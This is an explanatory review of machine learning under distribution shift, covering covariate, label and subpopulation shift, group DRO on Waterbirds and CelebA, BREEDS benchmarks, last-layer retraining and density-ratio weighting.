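# Learning under distribution shift: subpopulation shift, label propagation and linear regression guarantees

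## What can change between training data and new data?

Distribution shift occurs when people use a machine learning model on data that follow a different probability distribution from its training data. A developer may train a tumour detector on slides from a few hospitals, then sell it to many others. An ecologist may train a model to identify animals in pictures from one set of automatic cameras, then use it with new cameras somewhere else. *WILDS* (2020), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, includes both cases among its ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes how textbook methods assume that old and new data follow the same distribution. A model's accuracy can fall sharply when that assumption is false.

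No method can guarantee accuracy on new data without some assumption about how they relate to the training data. Label propagation and minimax linear regression start from different assumptions. Label propagation uses unlabelled data to carry labels from known subgroups to unseen ones. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) proved error bounds for it in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*. Minimax linear regression seeks the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error when the inputs change. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021) showed how to compute it in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*.

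### Source, target and risk

An input $x$ is whatever the model receives, such as an image or a patient's measurements. The label $y$ is the correct answer for that input. A labelled example contains both, and an unlabelled example contains only $x$. The labelled training data come from the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$. The examples the model will be used on come from the target distribution $p_T(x,y)$.

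A loss function scores a prediction against the true label. Classification usually uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Regression, where the label is a number, usually uses the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over a distribution, so with the 0–1 loss it is the probability of a mistake. Since the full distribution is not available, training minimises the average loss on the available examples, called the empirical risk. Those examples come from the source, so a low empirical risk is evidence about the source risk, but the person who deploys the model cares about the target risk.

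Part of the target risk may be unavoidable, because the labels are noisy or because the chosen type of model is too simple. Excess risk sets that part aside: it is the predictor's expected loss on the target minus that of the best predictor in the class considered. If a linear formula for house prices has a mean squared error of 5 on the target and the best possible linear formula has 4, the excess risk is 1. In the simplest setting that Lei and colleagues study, the label is $x^\top\beta^*$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $\beta^*$ is the vector of true coefficients. A predictor with estimated coefficients $\hat\beta$ then has a target risk of

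$$\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\big[(x^\top(\hat\beta-\beta^*))^2\big],$$

and the second term is the excess risk. An excess risk of zero is compatible with poor predictions, since the best formula in the class may itself be poor.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get blood from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so it asked university students to donate instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Healthy older men, whom the test would have to identify as healthy, were missing from the training data and lay outside the source support. Classical corrections give more weight to source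 examples that are more common in the target. They work only if the source support contains the target support, so they could not help here, where the source had no healthy older men to weight.

### Covariate shift, label shift and model shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be written as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ how likely each label is given the input. It can also be written as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, where $p(y)$ gives the share of each class and $p(x\mid y)$ describes how inputs are distributed within each class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that both factorizations are always valid, though one may be more convenient than the other.

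Training data can only help with predictions on new data if something stays fixed between the two. D2L illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures stay the same, but every "cat" is now labeled a dog and every "dog" a cat. Someone who sees only the new pictures cannot tell whether the labels have been swapped, and if they have, the old classifier is wrong wherever it used to be right. Each named type of shift specifies which factor may change, which rules out such cases or at least isolates them.

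**Covariate shift** means that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. ("Covariates" is the statistical term for inputs.) For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might have to sort cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but a drawing of a cat is still labelled "cat". In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that several published definitions of the term require $p(y\mid x)$ to stay fixed, but one requires it to change. The version with $p(y\mid x)$ fixed is now standard.

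For an input outside the source support, $p_S(y\mid x)$ has no definite value, because the source never produces that input. Saying that it "stays the same" then amounts to assuming one labelling rule for all inputs, seen and unseen. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pairs source inputs with target inputs and compares the label distributions within each pair, instead of comparing them at single inputs. It chooses the pairs by optimal transport, which is roughly the plan that moves one distribution onto the other over the least total distance.

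**Label shift** means that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained on data from a period when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift differs from covariate shift, which assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, because a change in $p(y)$ can change $p(y\mid x)$ a great deal. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough, whatever the season. A patient with a cough then has a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia when 0.1% of all patients have it, and a 32% chance when 5% do.

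**Model shift** means that the relationship between input and label changes, so that $p_S(y\mid x)\neq p_T(y\mid x)$. Many papers call it concept shift. For example, the names of soft drinks vary across the United States, so the right label for the same photograph of a fizzy drink depends on where the user lives. In linear regression, model shift means that the true coefficients differ between source and target. Model shift can change $p(y\mid x)$ in any way, whereas label shift changes it only in the way that follows from the new class shares, as in the cough example.

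Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift more narrowly, requiring $p(x)$ to stay the same in problems where the input causes the label. When both factors change, the change can still have structure, so their 2012 view that this case is too hard to solve was too pessimistic in general. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) examines shifts in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of $x$ times a function of $y$. These include any sequence of covariate and label shifts.

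Which assumption suits a problem often depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, which favours label shift for diagnosis. A cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, which favours covariate shift for fraud detection. However, covariate shift also holds when the label causes the input if the input completely determines the label, an exception that matters for images. In that case, $p(y\mid x)$ is always 0 or 1 and does not change with the class proportions.

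### Two meanings of subpopulation shift

A class usually contains subgroups, such as breeds within "dog" or regions within "school seen from a satellite". In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the subgroups within them change. Researchers use the term for two rather different problems.

In subpopulation shift, the target has the same subgroups as the source but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues write the source as a mixture $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d$ and the target as $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$, where $P_d$ is the fixed distribution of subgroup $d$ and only the weights $q_d$ differ. Every subgroup in the target also has some weight in the source.

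In the other problem, the target has new subgroups under the same class label. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, ask whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when all its training dogs were Poodles and Terriers. To build such tests, they grouped similar fine-grained classes from ImageNet, a large image collection, into broader ones, then randomly split the original classes within each broad class into non-overlapping source and target sets. Koh and colleagues would call this domain generalization, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, list it as attribute generalization, one of four basic types of subpopulation shift. A reader comparing two papers on "subpopulation shift" should check which problem each one studies.

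When only the proportions of subgroups change, the learner has labelled examples of every subgroup, though perhaps only a few of some. When a new subgroup appears, the learner has no labelled examples of it and must rely on what it shares with the old ones. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a subgroup that makes up one in ten thousand training examples is present but provides almost no useful information. Cai and colleagues use a definition that covers both cases. They pair each source subgroup with a target subgroup of the same class, and the two may coincide, overlap or be entirely separate. For example, poodles in the source can be paired with labradors in the target.

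Their paper also restates an example that this report uses throughout. *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that must tell vehicles from people. The vehicle class is 50% cars and 50% motorcycles in the source, but 10% cars and 90% motorcycles in the target. The first two rows below show the shares of all images, assuming that half the images in both source and target show vehicles. The third row shows a label shift that Li and colleagues present alongside this example, in which vehicles rise from 50% to 70% of the images, with the even split between cars and motorcycles carried over from the source.

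| | Cars | Motorcycles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Target after subpopulation shift | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Target after label shift | 35% | 35% | 30% |

After the subpopulation shift, the class shares are the same, but a typical vehicle looks different. This means $p(x\mid y)$ has changed, which rules out label shift. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) defines subpopulation shift as this change in $p(x\mid y)$. A motorcycle is labeled a vehicle in both distributions, so $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged and the example is a case of covariate shift. It is also a case of changed proportions, though it would be a case of new subgroups if the source had no motorcycles.

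Subpopulation shift does not always reduce to covariate shift. Suppose that half the training photographs of soft drinks come from a region where people say "soda" and half from one where they say "pop", and that 90% of the target photographs come from the "pop" region. Only the proportions have changed, but because the photograph does not reveal the region, the probability that "pop" is the right label for a given picture rises from 50% to 90%. Subpopulation shift reduces to covariate shift only if the label depends on the input in the same way in every subgroup.

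### What the learner may have from the target

Labels take money and time to collect, while inputs often take very little of either. What can be proved depends heavily on how many labels and inputs the learner (the person or program that fits the model) has from the target.

- **Nothing.** The developer must fix the model before seeing any target data. This is the usual position in domain generalization, where the learner may have several source domains to compare but no sample from the target. In the vehicle example, nothing would tell the developer that motorcycles are about to dominate.
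- **Unlabelled inputs.** This is unsupervised domain adaptation. The learner can compare $p_S(x)$ with $p_T(x)$ and see that pictures of one kind have become much more common, though nobody has said that they show vehicles. Cai and colleagues work here. Their only label information is a teacher classifier, a model with some accuracy on the source, which may be entirely wrong on the target. Unlabelled inputs cannot expose a swap of cats and dogs.
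- **A few labels.** Lei and colleagues allow for a small number of labelled target examples, far fewer than from the source, and their main case has none. Twenty labelled images from the vehicle target would include nine motorcycles on average. That is too few to train a good classifier from nothing, but it might be enough to notice that the old one is failing.

Each training example in WILDS includes its domain, such as the hospital or region. Many real datasets lack this information, and a developer may not know which subgroups exist.

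### What a worst-case guarantee covers

The learner seldom knows the target distribution exactly, so theorists define a family of possible targets and prove an upper bound on the risk that holds for all of them. When the subgroup proportions change, the family is all mixtures of the known subgroups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the subgroup risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that subgroup. Minimising the worst-case risk over mixtures is therefore equivalent to minimising the largest subgroup risk, and Yang and colleagues start from this equivalence.

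Suppose that one classifier mistakes 2% of cars and 10% of motorcycles for people. Its error on vehicles is 6% in the source and 9.2% in the target, and it cannot exceed 10% for any mixture of the two. A second classifier that mistakes 7% of each has an error of 7% for every mixture. The second classifier has a lower worst-case error, but anyone who chose by source accuracy would pick the first.

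In the regression theory, the true coefficients are unknown and can form any vector up to a given length. For each vector, Lei and colleagues average the excess risk over the noise in the labels. They look for the minimax estimator, which makes the largest of these averages as small as possible. Because the bound applies to an average over possible training labels, the excess risk can still be higher for an unlucky sample.

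A worst-case bound may be far higher than the error a user sees, because the worst target in the family may never occur. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail. A low bound is useful only if the real target belongs to the family. For example, the 10% limit above holds for any mixture of cars and motorcycles, but doesn't apply if the target includes buses.

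## Why do models fail on subpopulations that were rare or absent in training?

Suppose that a classifier mistakes 2% of cars and 30% of motorcycles for people. When motorcycles go from half of the vehicles to nine in ten, as in the vehicle example, its error on vehicles rises from 16% to 27.2%, even though the classifier has not changed. Someone who saw only the 16% would not know that the classifier does very well on cars and poorly on motorcycles.

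Training averages over subgroups too. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $\hat p_g$ for the share of training examples that belong to group $g$, and $\hat R_g(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on those examples. The empirical risk is then

$$\hat R(\theta)=\sum_g \hat p_g\,\hat R_g(\theta).$$

A group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the average error. Cutting its error from 40% to zero lowers the overall error by 0.4 percentage points, about the same as cutting the error on everyone else from 5% to 4.6%. If the model cannot do both, a slightly larger gain on the majority outweighs eliminating the rare group's errors.

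### Shortcuts that work only for the majority

A model may also rely on a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with the label in most but not all of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created a dataset called Waterbirds to study one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier that looked only at the background would be right 95% of the time.

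Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water. On this test set, the background-only classifier would be right half the time but would misclassify every waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to minimise average loss. Its average test accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%. They found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is rare among men. A network that classified hair colour was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group. In MultiNLI, a language dataset,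 the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are more common in the contradictions. Accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group.

The shortcut appears early in training. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, the network classified 86.2% of the training images correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the network must have learned to rely on something that misled it on that group, most likely the background. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, which implies that fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds, so class frequency may also have contributed.

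### Subgroups with no training examples

If the source had no motorcycles, the empirical risk would have no term for them. Two classifiers could have the same training loss and the same source risk even if one labeled every motorcycle a vehicle and the other labeled every motorcycle a person. More data from the same source would not distinguish them. How the trained model classifies a motorcycle then depends on the network's design, how it was trained, and the features motorcycles share with cars or people.

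BREEDS measures how often models fail on subpopulations that were absent from training. To build it, Santurkar and colleagues had to group ImageNet classes into broader ones. ImageNet's own hierarchy organises words by meaning, so "umbrella" and "roof" both count as coverings. The researchers edited the hierarchy by hand until each broad class contained things that look alike, then built four tasks from it.

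| Task | Broad classes | Subgroups in each | Example of source subgroups | Matching target subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 20 | Birds: king penguin, quail and eight others | Albatross, goose and eight others |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 8 | Primates: baboon, chimpanzee and two others | Capuchin, siamang and two others |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 4 | Dogs: bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
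| NON-LIVING-26 | 26 | 4 | Boats: gondola, trimaran | Catamaran, canoe |

They trained six networks on the source subgroups, and in most cases accuracy fell by more than 30% on the target. (Cai and colleagues later tested label propagation on ENTITY-30.)

A drop like that could mean the task is impossible, so Santurkar and colleagues also tested people. Paid annotators saw 20 source images from each of two unnamed classes, then sorted 12 new images into those classes. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on target images than on source images, and for ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the difference was within the margin of error. The best network was more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images. This comparison somewhat favours people, because they have seen many kinds of dog before, even if nobody tells them that the class is "dog".

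The networks had learned some features that carry over to the target. When Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer on labelled target images, accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of networks trained entirely on the target. They also tried training methods, such as erasing random patches of an image, that make networks less sensitive to small changes. These methods raised target accuracy, as a share of source accuracy, by at most a few percentage points.

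### High confidence on unseen subgroups

A wrong prediction does less harm if the model has low confidence in it. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tests whether confidence falls along with accuracy on unseen subgroups. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, in per cent, on two BREEDS tasks and on iNaturalist, where the network assigns species to 25 biological orders.

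| | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | Calibration error, seen | Calibration error, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 27.6 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 10.3 | 19.3 |

The other four networks they tested showed the same pattern. Confidence can fall further when the loss of accuracy comes from degraded images. Su and colleagues degraded images of the seen subgroups, with blur or noise for instance, until the network had lost as much accuracy as it lost on the unseen ones. On LIVING-17, its confidence fell by 19.0 points on the degraded images but by only 8.9 points on the unseen subgroups, whose clear photographs the network treats as ordinary images.

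Standard fixes helped only partly. Temperature scaling divides the network's output scores by a constant, which the developer chooses using held-out images from seen subgroups. On LIVING-17 it cut the calibration error to 2.2% for seen subgroups but left it at 19.6% for unseen ones. Low confidence was also a poor way to detect images from unseen subgroups. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of images from seen subgroups caught 12–16% of those from unseen subgroups on the two BREEDS tasks and a larger ImageNet task, and 6% on iNaturalist. A measure of distance from the training images in the network's feature space did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels collapses the subgroups of a class together, so a new subgroup looks like the old ones.

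Models were less overconfident on new subgroups when the training data was more varied. In the larger ImageNet task, "dog" had 117 seen subgroups and stayed well calibrated on new ones, while classes with few seen subgroups were the most overconfident. To separate variety from quantity, Su and colleagues kept the number of images per class fixed and raised the number of subgroups from one to four. The gap in calibration error between seen and unseen subgroups fell from 31 to 23 points. Variety may also explain why the iNaturalist results are milder, since each order there has about 137 seen species on average.

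These networks were trained from scratch. When Su and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the gap on the larger ImageNet task fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and the distance measure became fairly good at detecting unseen subgroups. They did not test today's large vision-language models, which are trained on far more varied images, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

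### Minimising the loss of the worst group

If average loss neglects small groups, one remedy is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. This is the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups. In training, the average over each group's examples stands in for the expectation. The developer must know the group of every training example, but the finished model doesn't need the group of a new input. A group with no training examples has no loss to include, so the method cannot protect it.

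Sagawa and colleagues solve the problem by giving each group a weight that changes during training. The algorithm multiplies a group's weight by $\exp(\eta\times\text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the model, multiplying each example's gradient by its group's weight. As a simplified example, take $\eta=1$ and two groups with starting weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Their new weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the next update depends mostly on the group with the higher loss.

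A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. This equivalence can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex case in which group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

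### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large networks can reach nearly zero loss on every training example. If the average loss is zero, every group's loss is also zero, because losses cannot be negative. The same network then minimises both the average loss and the largest group loss, which is the group DRO objective. Reweighting the losses does little at that point, because the weights multiply gradients that are already close to zero.

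The failure on rare groups shows up only on new data. For each group, the test loss equals the training loss plus a generalisation gap, and group DRO acts only on the training loss. A network can memorise 56 images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones. Under standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on their worst groups in all three datasets. The table shows their worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, with those settings and with two forms of stronger regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

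| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

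Under standard settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it does not help in this regime, although the Waterbirds result is an exception. The argument above shows that the two objectives share a minimum, but two training runs may still end at different networks. In practice, the loss only approaches zero, so the group weights may still affect which network training reaches.

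A strongly regularised model cannot fit every training example, and the training objective affects which groups it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1. With training on average loss, accuracy on the worst group, which was rare, was then only 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. Stronger regularisation without group DRO therefore reduced worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, the stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

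Models still generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. In the regularised Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, the extra term is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training gives the smaller group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

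In a final comparison with wider tuning, group DRO beat equal sampling on all three datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and much higher on MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%), where equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

All of these results, and the tuning behind them, depend on knowing the groups. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings on a Waterbirds validation set in which each type of bird was equally common on both backgrounds. A validation set of the same size (1,199 images) but with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to choose settings reliably. However, the groups need not be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original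 four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the correct groups and 37.8% when the model was trained to minimize average loss.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A network that classifies Waterbirds by background may still have learned features that describe the bird. Deep feature reweighting uses this. It keeps all the layers of the trained network except the last, then fits a new last layer on held-out data in which every group has equal weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write its objective as

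$$\min_h\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\gamma\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the fixed feature vector for image $i$, $h$ is the new linear layer, $\mathcal G$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ is the number of held-out examples in group $g$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

In the Waterbirds training data, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. Once all four groups have equal weight, it agrees 50% of the time and is useless as a predictor, so fitting the new layer favours the features that describe the bird. Using held-out images also avoids the problem of zero training loss, because the network has not memorised them and a linear layer with a weight penalty has much less capacity to do so than the whole network. The method cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers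 failed to learn, which may be why retraining the last layer closed only part of the gap on BREEDS.

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI all contain a known shortcut, so success on them may not carry over to other kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Change is Hard* by comparing 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods helped with spurious correlations and rare classes, but helped little when an attribute was rare across the whole dataset or appeared only at test time. Yang and colleagues also found that picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

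### Training without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example can take as much work as labelling its class. ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no group labels for the training set. It first trains a network briefly in the ordinary way and computes a prototype for each class, which is the average of the feature vectors of its training images. Each image then gets a margin, its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the other prototype. A waterbird on land should have a low margin, because its background resembles that of most landbirds. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with a penalty on the difference between the losses on the two halves. Finally, it retrains the last layer for several saved versions of the network and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

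The last step still needs group labels for the validation set, which in Waterbirds means 1,199 images instead of 4,795. ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, where a model has to detect toxic comments about different identity groups. The average over the three datasets was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Wang and colleagues took the earlier figures from published papers with different protocols, so a gap of three points is only weak evidence that ProME is better.

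A comparison with matched settings suggests that much of the benefit comes from retraining the last layer. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% when the margins came from the network being trained and 69.0% when they came from a separate fixed network. After retraining, the figures were 90.3% and 90.6%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on worst-group accuracy, but it guarantees almost nothing on Waterbirds, so the case for using ProME there rests on its test results. The bound subtracts a term $\rho$, defined so that for each true group, at least one of the two halves ProME creates gives every event a probability within $\rho$ of its probability in that group. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and each half has about 2,400 images, so these birds make up at most 2.3% of either half but 100% of their own group. Therefore $\rho$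 is at least 97.7%, and the guaranteed worst-group accuracy is at most 2.3%.

### Rare groups and outliers

Some methods use no group labels, even for validation. They give more weight to the training examples with the highest losses, on the assumption that those examples come from neglected groups. But an example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong or its measurements are corrupt, and extra weight on such outliers makes the model worse. Methods that protect against outliers instead give high-loss examples less weight.

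Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, try to handle both subpopulation shift and outliers. When the total loss is a weighted sum over examples, their method first discards the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses, then minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the rest. With 1,000 examples, $\epsilon=5\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, it discards 50 examples and minimises the average loss over the worst 95 of the remaining 950.

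This protects a rare group only if the first step doesn't discard it. On Waterbirds, discarding 5% would remove about 240 images, roughly the number of birds on the "wrong" background. If those images had the highest losses, the method would discard the examples it should protect. Loss alone is not enough to distinguish rare examples from faulty ones, so choosing $\epsilon$ amounts to guessing how much of the data is bad.

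Kim and colleagues tested the method on survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. Survival losses depend on comparisons between patients, so the method adjusts weights gradually instead of discarding examples. They scored models by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model orders correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. In a simulation, the training data contained 90% from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers. A standard model had a C-index of about 0.55 on its worst group. With $\alpha=10\%$ and no allowance for outliers, the method's score fluctuated widely during training, but with $\epsilon=5\%$ it settled near 0.70. The test was favourable to the method because the rare group was larger than the fraction discarded.

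The results on real patients were less clear. Kim and colleagues added artificial outliers to METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, by giving some of the highest-risk patients survival times that contradicted their predicted risk. In one set of linear models, the worst-group C-index was 0.501 for the standard model, 0.574 for a method that only emphasises high losses, and 0.613 for their method. On FLC, a dataset of blood-protein measurements, the scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Their method also predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the standard model on FLC, with an error score of 0.119 against 0.100.

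## What can be guaranteed when the new data have no labels?

Group DRO and the other methods above learn only from labelled source examples. A developer who also has unlabelled target inputs, such as scans from a new hospital that no doctor has read yet, can use them, but any guarantee about the target error still needs an assumption about their labels.

### Weighting source examples by the density ratio

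The most common assumption is covariate shift. It allows the developer to correct for the change in inputs by giving each source example a weight, the density ratio $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Let $L(x)$ be a predictor's expected loss at input $x$. Since $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, so does $L(x)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_T[L]=\int p_T(x)L(x)\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,L(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_S[wL].$$

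The target risk equals the weighted source risk. The middle step divides by $p_S(x)$, so the source must cover every input the target can produce.

In the vehicle example, a car has a weight of 5/25 = 0.2 and a motorcycle 45/25 = 1.8. For the classifier that mistakes 2% of cars and 30% of motorcycles for people, the weighted error on source vehicles is $0.5\times0.2\times2\%+0.5\times1.8\times30\%=27.2\%$, which equals its error on target vehicles.

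Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the losses on $n$ source examples all have variance $v$. Their weighted average, $\sum_i w_iL_i/\sum_i w_i$, has variance $v\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. The weights have a mean of 1 over the source, so for large $n$ this is about $v\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]/n$. An ordinary average of $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ target losses would be equally noisy, and statisticians call this number the effective sample size. For vehicles, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=0.5\times0.2^2+0.5\times1.8^2=1.64$, so 1,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about 610. This is a rule of thumb, because losses do not all have the same variance. For the classifier above, which makes most of its mistakes on motorcycles, the figure is closer to 580.

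The loss is much larger when many features shift at once. Suppose that the source is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every coordinate, and the target is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by a vector $\delta$. The density ratio is $w(x)=\exp(\delta^\top x-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2)$. Since $\mathbb{E}_S[\exp(2\delta^\top x)]=\exp(2\lVert\delta\rVert^2)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=\exp(-\lVert\delta\rVert^2)\exp(2\lVert\delta\rVert^2)=\exp(\lVert\delta\rVert^2).$$

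A shift of 0.5 in one coordinate gives $\exp(0.25)=1.28$, which reduces the effective sample size by about a fifth. The same shift in each of 40 coordinates gives $\lVert\delta\rVert^2=10$ and divides the effective sample size by about 22,000, so a million source examples count as about 45. Half of the million have a weight below 0.007, and a small minority determine the result.

A change in spread can be worse than a change in mean. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives which moments of the weights exist when both distributions are Gaussian. Its formula shows that $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is infinite once the target variance is at least twice the source variance. The source still covers every input, but it produces the target's extreme inputs so rarely that the weights there grow without bound.

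Large weights also complicate the theory. Most generalisation bounds require a loss with an upper limit, and a weighted loss may have none even if the original loss does. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) instead requires a limit on a moment of the loss, such as its mean square. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, show that large weights limit every estimator of the average of an unknown smooth function over the target. If the density ratio can be as large as $B$, the smallest achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to $B$.

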